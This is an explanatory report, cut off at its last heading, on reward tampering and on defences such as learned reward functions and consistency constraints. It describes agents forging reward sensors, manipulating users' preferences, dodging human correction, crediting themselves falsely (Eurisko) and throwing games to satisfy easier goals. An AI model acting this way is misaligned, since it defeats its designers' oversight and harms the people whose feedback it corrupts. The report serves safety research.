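# Learned reward functions and utilities bound to the real world as defences against reward corruption

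## How an agent's reward can be corrupted

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent receives a numerical reward and chooses actions to make its total reward as large as possible. Designers choose the reward so that a high total goes with doing the job well. Reward corruption occurs whenever the reward the agent receives differs from the one the designers meant to give. A broken sensor or a careless rule can cause this. The agent can also cause it, because it gains whenever the reward signal goes up, whether or not the job gets done.

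Designers can try to prevent an agent from tampering with its reward signal. Two other proposals try to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. In the first, the agent treats reward as evidence about a goal it does not fully know, so a forged reward is only bad evidence about that goal. In the second, the agent scores states of the world as its own model represents them, so forging a sensor reading does not raise its score.

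### The reward process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the world is in some state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on that state and that action. Each state brings a reward Rₜ. In a textbook the reward simply arrives. In a real machine something has to produce it, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call that machinery the reward process. A sensor collects information about the state. An implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, turns the information into a number. Often there is also a channel through which people update the function, for instance by rating the agent's behaviour. (A utility function is something broader: a rule that scores whole outcomes or histories,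 by which an agent ranks what might happen.)

Write Θₜ for the settings of the implemented reward function at time t, and Θ* for the settings the designers have in mind. The same state then has two rewards:

observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: R*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

A standard agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives, while its designers care about the rewards they intended to give. This does no harm as long as the two rise and fall together, which is an implicit assumption of the textbook setting. But *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that every task specification has a physical form somewhere, such as a file on a computer or preferences in a person's head. An agent acting in the real world may be able to change it, unlike one confined to a simulator.

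### Three kinds of tampering, and one fault that is not tampering

Reward tampering is corruption that the agent causes by acting on the process that produces its reward. The AI developer Anthropic compares it to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their monthly salary.

In function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that plays for the score could in principle use the bug to rewrite the score.

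Feedback tampering is function tampering that works through people. Designers often train a reward function on human data, and an agent that deals with humans can influence that data. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is meant to satisfy its users' preferences but nudges them to choose destinations that are easier to reach. The users may be sincerely content, but the system has changed the preferences it was meant to satisfy.

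Input tampering feeds the reward function false information about the world without changing the function itself. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

An agent's reward can be corrupted without any of these tricks if the designers wrote the reward badly. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The reward function ran as written and the sensor readings were accurate, but the observed reward still departed from the intended reward. This is therefore reward corruption, though it is gaming rather than tampering. The difference matters for any defence because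 an agent with no reason to tamper with its reward process will still flip blocks if that process rewards flipping.

The border between gaming and tampering is not always sharp. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function by altering its input. It counts as tampering because the agent pushes the relation between sensor and world outside the range the designers allowed for. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but designers allow for that. Function tampering depends on the designers' assumptions too, since a tile in a game or a file on a disk is a reward function only because someone treats it as one. The mathematics of a decision process is therefore not enough to determine whether tampering has happened.

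Function tampering and input tampering both appeared in programs well before researchers had names for them. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. Each heuristic had a rating called its Worth. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, describes a heuristic called H59 that quickly reached nearly the top rating of 999. Lenat could not at first see why, but it turned out that H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Today this would be called input tampering, because the rating rule worked as designed but used a false record. H59 didn't need a plan to do this, because Eurisko was searching over rules that could affect their own ratings. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*,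 Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of the problem, adds a second Eurisko story that is closer to function tampering. Running overnight, the program changed its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as highly as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning.

### The delusion box

Eurisko was a peculiar program, and a more intelligent agent might not fail as it did. Ring and Orseau examined this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using agents of unlimited intelligence. They modelled them on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful here because its failures can't be due to limited intelligence.

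In this setup, a delusion box sits between the agent and the world. The box applies a function d to each observation e from the world, and the agent receives o = d(e). Each of the agent's actions consists of a program for the box, which sets d, and an ordinary action in the outside world. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. A reinforcement learner's observation includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to always report a reward of 1.

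Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone in a world that has one. Using the box is worth more than p × 1, even on the gloomy assumption that the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1, where the last term generously grants the agent full reward in every world without a box. The first bound overtakes the second when p > 1 − p(1 − r), that is, when

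p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of what the box does. If it expects 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. A higher honest reward therefore delays the switch, but as long as that reward is below the maximum, enough evidence for the box will bring the switch about. Both bounds favour not using the box, so the agent may well switch earlier. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a full theorem, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn what the box does.

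They gave three other agents access to the box. One seeks a goal defined on its observations, one tries to predict its next observation, and one seeks knowledge of its environment. The first two use the box as well. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids using it constantly, because observations it writes itself teach it nothing about the outside world. Removing the reward signal therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. The goal-seeker has no reward channel to forge, but it can forge the observations that determine whether it has reached its goal.

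The name "wireheading", which many writers use for reward tampering, comes from experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. A rat could press a lever to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Yampolskiy recounts that it pressed without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and lost all interest in food and water. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for a reinforcement learner. The reinforcement learner can forge its reward and still see everything else, while the goal-seeker and the predictor have to blind themselves by overwriting their observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent and its reward function share one sensor, tampering deprives the agent of information it may need, and that giving them separate sensors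 removes this deterrent.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through their proposals in a small gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the version with a changeable reward function the board looks like this:

| | Agent | Wall | Goal | Goal |
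|---|---|---|---|---|
| | User | | | |
| | | Diamond | Rock | |
| Rock setting | | | | Rock |
| Diamond setting | | | | |

The two tiles at the lower left are the reward function. Each holds a value of −1 or +1, and the observed reward at each step is

Rₜ = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal).

A setting flips whenever the agent stands on its tile. Visiting the user tile sets both settings to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start of the game, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designers count on the agent to visit the user tile, which corrects the mistake, and to stay off the setting tiles.

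A standard agent can instead walk around the user, which keeps the rock setting at +1, and step on the diamond tile, which raises the diamond setting to +1. Rocks and diamonds are then both rewarded, so with one of each in the goal, the agent's observed reward is 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. Avoiding the user is feedback tampering, and stepping on the tile is a straightforward case of function tampering. An agent doesn't have to be ideal to discover such strategies. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard agent on an earlier version of the game, in which it could change the rules by pushing a word around the board, and it quickly discovered that tampering earned more reward.

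Another version of the board covers input tampering. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to its right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the agent's view, and the fakes stay there as the agent moves. Adding a fifth fake clears them all, so the agent can always restore its view. An agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

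### Reading a causal influence diagram

To show that a design removes the motive to tamper, we need a way to tell which motives an agent can have. An instrumental goal is something an agent brings about because it leads to more reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can cause the event and that the event raises the agent's observed reward.

A causal influence diagram shows both conditions. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and other facts about the world, and diamonds for the rewards or utilities that the agent maximises. A solid arrow means that one thing may causally influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square marks what the agent knows when it decides. One then looks for directed paths, which follow the arrows from a decision to a reward. In the gridworld, the designers want the agent to earn reward through the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂,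 where its action moves the rocks and diamonds and this changes the reward. The tampering path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, runs through the settings of the reward function. Changing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this reading rule as a theorem for diagrams with a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. A diagram admits an incentive to control X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The proof in one direction is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's choice cannot alter X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, altering X cannot alter utility. In either case the agent can gain nothing through X, whatever the probabilities in the rest of the model.

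Although a missing path rules out an instrumental goal, the presence of a path does not prove that the agent has one. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that structure contains it, and an arrow permits a dependence without guaranteeing it. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering, even though the path through Θ₂ is still in the diagram.

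This helps with a safety argument because the designer wants to show that an incentive is absent. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may have an incentive to manipulate users' opinions, because the posts affect the opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. Everitt and colleagues remove this path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system still has an incentive to choose appealing posts, but no longer has one to change the user's opinions. This protection depends on how good the predictions are, and they must describe the user as they were before the system began recommending posts.

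A second rule for reading the diagrams applies to agents that learn their goal. If every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for that node is to make it more informative. Pursuing that goal may still be harmful, since, as Everitt and colleagues observe, an agent might forcibly interrogate its user to get information. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. The analysis also depends on the diagram's arrows being correct.

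### Yampolskiy's list of remedies

Lenat eventually responded to H59 by setting apart a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have reached any ordinary safeguard. Yampolskiy lists this approach, the inaccessible reward function, first among his remedies. Designers might hide the function, encrypt it or build it into hardware. He expects this to work for early systems but backfire in superintelligent ones, for three reasons. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one that has it. A superintelligent agent is likely to break the security or get a third party to do so. And if it realises that its designers shut it out on purpose, it may try to influence them. Everitt and colleagues also do not expect isolation or encryption to keep pace with agents' capabilities.

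Yampolskiy's list includes several other defences. Designers could let the agent edit its reward function but reset it after a while, though the agent could string temporary edits together. They could build in a revulsion against such edits, or adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to changes in its goal, though Yampolskiy thinks indirect actions and third parties could get around this. They could rely on outside policing, or on competition that weeds out machines that wirehead, though a single dominant system would have no competitors. He also records a widespread belief that a sufficiently rational agent will choose not to wirehead, but he doubts that any agent can predict the effects of changing itself well enough.

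The two remaining entries are the defences this report examines. Yampolskiy calls the first a "learned reward function" and takes it from Daniel Dewey. The agent starts with a large pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and learns from its observations which deserve more weight. Yampolskiy worries that the agent "may learn to value an undesirable target". The second defence is to make the utility function "be bound to the real world", an idea he draws partly from Hibbard. The designers would encode the goal as some state of the universe, not as a proxy measure for it, and the agent would have to be able to tell the two apart. Yampolskiy says only that it is "not obvious as to how this can be achieved".

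## Treating reward as evidence about an unknown goal

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) sets out the learned-goal defence. The paper concerns very intelligent agents running on real hardware that their own actions can affect. Dewey compares three agents that plan the same way and differ only in how they score the futures they predict.

### Three ways to score a future

Let h be a complete interaction history, consisting of every action the agent takes and every observation it receives. When the agent considers an action a, it estimates the probability P(h | a) that each complete history would occur if it took that action, given what has happened so far. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

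A reward maximiser scores an action by the total reward it expects from then on:

Σₕ P(h | a) × (future rewards in h)

Dewey argues that a reward-maximising agent's goal is always reward, whatever it learns from its environment. The agent may learn that pleasing its designers brings reward, but it will please them only as a means to that goal. Dewey also thinks the usual comparison between an agent that has seized control of its rewards and a drug user is imperfect. Pleasure makes people less active, but the agent still wants future rewards, so it will keep acquiring energy, space and freedom from interference.

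An observation-utility maximiser replaces the sum of rewards with a function U that scores the whole history:

Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

The name is slightly misleading, because U takes observations as input but need not assign them value for their own sake. In Dewey's account, a well-designed U uses the whole history to estimate what has probably happened in the real world, and then averages the values of the possible outcomes. If the agent puts a pleasing picture in front of its camera, the history includes that action, so U should give the picture no weight. The agent also usually gains nothing by rewriting U, because it judges the plan to do so by its current U. The camera argument assumes, however, that tampering leaves signs in the history and that U can detect them.

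Somebody also has to write this U before the agent starts, which is the work that reinforcement learning seemed to avoid. Dewey's value learner gets around this with a pool of candidate utility functions. For each candidate u, a second distribution P₂(u | h) gives the probability that u is the right one, given the history:

Σₕ P₁(h | a) × Σᵤ P₂(u | h) × u(h)

P₁ predicts histories, and P₂ specifies what each history indicates about the goal. The designers decide what counts as evidence when they choose P₂. This evidence can include rewards and spoken instructions.

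*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the formula with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich when you are either at home or at work. One candidate utility function values a delivery to your home, the other a delivery to your workplace, and the drone initially assigns each a probability of 1/2. It can ask where you are, but asking carries a small penalty. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and the penalty for asking is 0.1.

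| Plan | Scored with the drone's present probabilities | Scored with its probabilities at the end of each history |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to your home without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then fly where you say | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the drone scores futures by its present probabilities, it has no reason to ask. Either destination satisfies one candidate and fails the other, so asking only lowers the score by 0.1. Dewey's formula uses the last column, scoring each future by what the drone will know about the goal in that future. The value learner therefore asks, because in every history where it has asked, it ends up certain of the right candidate and satisfies it, for a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

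### Two objections to the formulas

One can write any agent as an observation-utility maximiser, so having this form does not in itself make an agent safer than a reward maximiser. For a given agent, let U(h) be 1 if every action in h is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Whatever maximises this U will act exactly as the original agent does, even if the original does nothing but forge its own reward. For a reward maximiser, one can simply let U be the sum of the rewards.

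The formula fits good and bad agents alike, so any protection has to come from the particular U. One could object that the 0-or-1 function is illegitimate because nobody can calculate it without running the original agent, so it plays no part in choosing the actions. That is a good reason not to use the function to explain an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't help with safety.

A similar trick, giving the observation-utility maximiser a single reward equal to U(h) at the very end, fails to turn it back into a reward maximiser. In Dewey's setup, rewards arrive from the environment as part of the agent's observations, so some device in the world would have to calculate U(h) and send the result, and the agent could interfere with that device. An agent that evaluates U as part of its own planning doesn't depend on such a device.

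*Value learners & wireheading* raises a related objection to the value learner. Define

V(h) = Σᵤ P₂(u | h) × u(h).

V depends only on h, so it is a fixed utility function over histories, and the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with U = V. Your answer to the drone's question doesn't change V, even though the drone seems to acquire a goal when you give it. Both before and after you answer, V gives a high score to histories in which you say "home" and the sandwich then goes to your home.

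I think this objection is correct as mathematics, and it tells the designer where to look.

A value learner is only as safe as its rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose the drone can also send itself a message that reads "I'm at home" without lowering its score. If any such message counts as evidence under P₂, the forged message makes the drone certain that your home is the right destination. It flies there and scores 1, which beats the 0.9 for asking honestly, though half the time you are at work and go hungry. If messages the drone wrote itself don't count as evidence under P₂, the same formula gives a score of only 0.5 for forging one and flying to your home.

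Dewey answers this in a footnote, where he argues that an agent cannot deliberately raise or lower the probability of any utility function as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms. The gullible drone seems to do this, since it can plan to move the probability of "home" from 1/2 to 1. It can do so because P₁ and P₂ treat the forged message differently. Under P₁, the message will say "home" wherever you are, which is correct, while P₂ treats the message as if you had sent it. Each is a proper probability distribution, but the two don't form one consistent set of beliefs, and Dewey's formula doesn't require them to. Dewey does call the design of the distributions and the pool "crucial and non-trivial". *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on the subject, goes further and lists "have a prior, update it based on evidence" among the processes that an AI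 can manipulate. According to the post, part of the trouble is that designers have to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences.

The formula is also hard to approximate. It requires the agent to look ahead to the end of its life, which no real machine can do. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only N steps ahead. This agent would prefer its successor at the next step to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2, so that they all plan up to the same moment. This gives it a reason, which the ideal value learner lacks, to modify itself or limit its own future options.

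Even the version with a fixed utility function has unsettled details. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, to utilities over interaction histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be treated as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance, and they study ways to calculate expected utility from the resulting imprecise probabilities. The choice matters because a utility function over histories needs some value for a history that breaks off.

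### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply Dewey's idea to ordinary reward signals and try to fix the mismatch between the two distributions. They simplify the setting to one action followed by one reward.

The agent's action a leads to a state s. A principal, for example a chess judge, looks at the state and issues an inner reward ř = u*(s), where u* is the true utility function. This inner reward is the intended reward of the previous section. The agent never sees it. The agent sees the observed reward

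r = dₛ(ř),

where dₛ is a delusion function that describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward in state s. With an honest sensor, dₛ leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rewired the sensor to report 1 whatever happens, dₛ turns every reward into 1. This is close to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that it alters only the reward and not the rest of what the agent observes.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One of them, B, covers what it expects to happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. B takes tampering into account, so if the agent understands its sensor, it knows that a rewired sensor will output a reward of 1.

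C is a distribution over possible goals, where C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function. It also gives its own prediction of rewards, C(r | s), which is the total prior probability of the candidate utility functions that assign the value r to state s. When the agent observes r in state s, it rules out every candidate that assigns s a different value and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which gives the updated probability C(u | s, r). This update treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward.

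The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will then believe about the goal:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵣ B(r | s) × Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s)

### Why learning alone does not help

An agent that simply maximises V is no better than a reward maximiser. The last sum in the formula shows why. After observing r, the agent believes only in candidates for which u(s) = r. Their average value for s is therefore r as well (assuming the pool contains at least one such candidate), and the formula shrinks to

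V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵣ B(r | s) × r,

which is expected reward. The agent holds beliefs about a true goal and updates them by Bayes' rule, and it still chooses the same actions as an agent with no such beliefs.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess player that can bring about one of two situations, a neutral one or a lost game, and can set its reward sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

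| | Prior probability | Neutral | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent already thinks it more likely that losing is bad. Now suppose it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to report 1. Only u₂ gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent's probability for u₂ rises from 1/3 to 1. By u₂ the lost game is worth 1, and the value of the plan is

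0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1.

Both candidate goals assign a value of 0 to the neutral situation with an honest sensor. The agent therefore loses the game on purpose, by arranging to be persuaded of the less likely goal, which is easier to satisfy.

The problem also arises without numerical rewards, in agents that infer a person's goals from what the person does or ask the person what to do. Everitt and Hutter fit both kinds into the same framework by letting r stand for the person's action or advice. Such an agent can steer itself towards an easy goal in the same way if it can falsify what it sees or hears.

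### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to limit which actions the agent may consider. They assume that in every state with an honest sensor, B and C make the same predictions about reward. If the chess player's sensor is honest and it has lost, for instance, both should say that the reward will be −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. An action is consistency-preserving if

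B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The constrained agent takes the consistency-preserving action with the highest V.

The plan to lose and rig the sensor fails this test, because B assigns a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3. To apply the test, the designers only need to be able to query the agent's probabilities. They do not have to tell the agent that rigging a sensor is forbidden, or work out which limb movements would damage one. They also do not have to determine from the agent's internal state whether its sensor is accurate, which would be very hard if that state is a pattern of activity in a neural network.

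The theorem states that for consistency-preserving actions the value reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵤ C(u) × u(s).

To prove it, take any state s that a permitted action might lead to, and any candidate u. Bayes' rule gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The probability that the agent expects to give u after seeing its reward is then

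Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

Because the action is permitted, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel. This leaves C(u) × Σᵣ C(r | s, u). The sum is 1 because u assigns exactly one value to s, so the expected later probability of u equals its present probability, C(u). Putting this into the formula for V gives the theorem.

The middle step is closely related to conservation of expected ethics, a principle Armstrong (2015) introduced in *Motivated Value Selection*. The step does not stop the agent from learning. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your mind about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. Deluding yourself would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

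Observed reward has dropped out of the final formula. The agent can raise its score only by changing the state, as a utility agent does, whose designers give it a fixed function for scoring states of the world. In the chess example, the neutral situation is still worth 0, but losing with an honest sensor is now worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

The agent prefers not to lose.

The reduced formula is simple, and an agent that maximised it directly would work for a single step. Over many steps, however, it would either keep the same C(u) for ever and learn nothing, or have a slightly different goal after each new reward. In the second case, its present goal would give it a reason to prevent the next update and, in the extreme, to remove its own ability to learn. The constrained agent avoids this because it judges outcomes by what it will believe later, which is also why the sandwich drone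 asks its question.

### The experiment, and where the prior comes from

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, sign reversed, always −3, and always 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The prior covered ten utility functions and gave more weight to the simpler ones. The agent could move directly to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent chose only among states that passed the consistency test, and under most parameter settings these were exactly the states with accurate sensors.

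This confirms the algebra more than it tests the method. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same ten utility functions, so they knew a matching C existed. They also gave the agent two states in which the sensor was guaranteed to be accurate, and the agent used these to work out C.

In the chess example, suppose the designers know that the sensor is honest in some lost game, and B predicts −1 there with probability 2/3. Only u₁ gives a lost game the value −1, so C(u₁) must be 2/3. An honest neutral state would not have helped, since both candidates give it the value 0. With more candidates, the designers have to solve a set of linear equations, and the number of honest states they need is at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels. Ten functions and seven levels therefore require at least two states, and two well-chosen ones were enough to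 recover C perfectly.

A realistic agent would have a vastly larger pool, and perhaps no prior over it would match B. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much error the theorem can tolerate. They also consider starting from C and building B to match, but the designers would then have to specify how every state distorts the reward. Designers who could do that could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly, without the constraint.

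### What the constraint permits

The theorem removes a motive for delusion, but the agent may still delude itself by accident. In the neutral chess position, the reward is 0 under both candidates. A sensor stuck at 0 gives the same reward, so the agent can break its sensor this way, pass the test and lose nothing. In the lost game, neither a sensor stuck at 0 nor one that swaps −1 and 1 passes under Everitt and Hutter's definition, although they state that both do. C assigns −1 a probability of 2/3, whereas B assigns it 0 with the stuck sensor and 1/3 with the swapped one. The swap would pass only if the two candidates were equally likely.

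To rule out such accidents, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay accurate unless an agent deliberately interferes with them. Interference usually takes effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it should leave its sensors alone. They also rely on this assumption when they treat observed reward as inner reward in C. The assumption seems reasonable for a robot that would have to open its own casing to interfere, but less so for an agent whose ordinary work happens to alter the files or people its reward comes from. The theorem also doesn't protect the agent from someone else tampering with its sensors.

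A badly chosen pool of candidates can bring back the motive to rig the sensor. Suppose one candidate assigns to each state whatever reward the agent would observe there, forged or not. This candidate is consistent with every reward the agent receives, so no evidence can count against it, and it assigns high value to rigging the sensor. Everitt and Hutter show that the problem disappears if no candidate depends on the state of the sensor. But to build such a pool, the designers need to know which part of the agent's representation describes the sensor, and the consistency test was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge. Everitt and Hutter suggest that harmful candidates might have too little prior weight to matter, but they don't prove it.

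The restriction to a single step is easier to remove. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the test to policies, which are rules for choosing actions over time. It separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that learns the reward function. A policy passes if the planner expects the learner to assign each possible reward function the same probability in the future, on average, as it does now. An agent restricted to such policies has no direct incentive to corrupt the data it learns from.

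The extended test can also reject honest learning. The drone's planner may have already worked out that you are at home while the part that learns the goal still gives each destination a probability of 1/2. The planner then expects your truthful answer to move "home" from 1/2 to 1, so the test classifies the question as manipulation. Everitt and Hutter warn that if the planner can perfectly predict what the learner will conclude, there may be no policy that passes. One partial fix is to compare the learner's expected beliefs with those it would reach under some default policy. The planner's and learner's beliefs cannot differ in an agent that uses a single set of Bayesian beliefs for both the world and its goal, but the calculations for such an agent are often intractable, and engineers find it more convenient to build systems from separate parts.

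## Learning processes the agent cannot steer

If an agent's planner can predict what its learner will conclude, the agent can seek out evidence that leads to an easy goal and avoid the rest. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. An agent that learns its values by asking people questions, for example, can get the answers it prefers without forging them, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, or rephrasing the question.

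Armstrong's example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a probability of 1/2. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask its programmers before choosing.

Suppose the agent has no idea what the answer will be. If it asks, it will either bake one cake and value that at 1, or kill three people and value that at 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best plan is to kill three people, which is worth 1.5 because each death counts for half. So it asks. Now suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent kills three people without asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3, and it would go to some trouble to hear the answer even though it already knew what it would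 be.

The agent knows what it would be told and still holds its probability at 1/2. Conservation of expected ethics, the principle close to the middle step of Everitt and Hutter's proof, forbids this. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(u is correct) after a ] = P(u is correct) now.

This condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source now offers to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will end up making one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet listening leaves the expected probability of each value at 1/2, because the case is symmetrical between cake and death. The message changes only how the right value depends on a fact, namely which option is hard.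 Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact h:

E[ P(u is correct | h) after a ] = P(u is correct | h) now.

An agent that satisfies this condition gains nothing by avoiding the message. But Armstrong doesn't offer a general way to build such an agent, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed this into a general theory. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R once the history h is complete. (These functions score complete histories, so strictly speaking they are utility functions.)

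A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the history is merely evidence about which environment the agent is in. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), linking each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions it might arrive at, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

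Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent can't expect its actions to shift the probabilities it assigns to environments, and the reward functions depend only on the environment.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who has settled on banking, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who has settled on medicine. What the child believes about the parents determines whether it can manipulate the process:

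| What the child believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it. If their answers are independent and each parent is equally likely to name either career, the child's choice of parent doesn't change the probability of each career. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the family settles it. A child who knows this determines the career when it chooses which parent to ask.

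Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career turns out to be right:

| | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child expects a reward of 9 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, and asks the mother. This choice is certain to give it less reward under every goal it might have. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. They also prove that, for every riggable process, suitable replacements for the candidate reward functions will make the optimal agent do so, even if the rest of the process is unchanged.

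Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way. The agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose, because that is much easier than winning.

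The earlier result has a partial converse. For any unriggable process, the set of possible environments can be enlarged so that some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. In the chess player's case, the enlarged set includes worlds where the coin would have landed differently if the agent had acted differently. The reward functions attached to those worlds can be odd mixtures, such as one and a half times one reward minus half of the other. Because the optimal behaviour is the same, an agent with this uninfluenceable process also throws the game. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but the agent may still learn from the wrong facts.

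### A hidden reward

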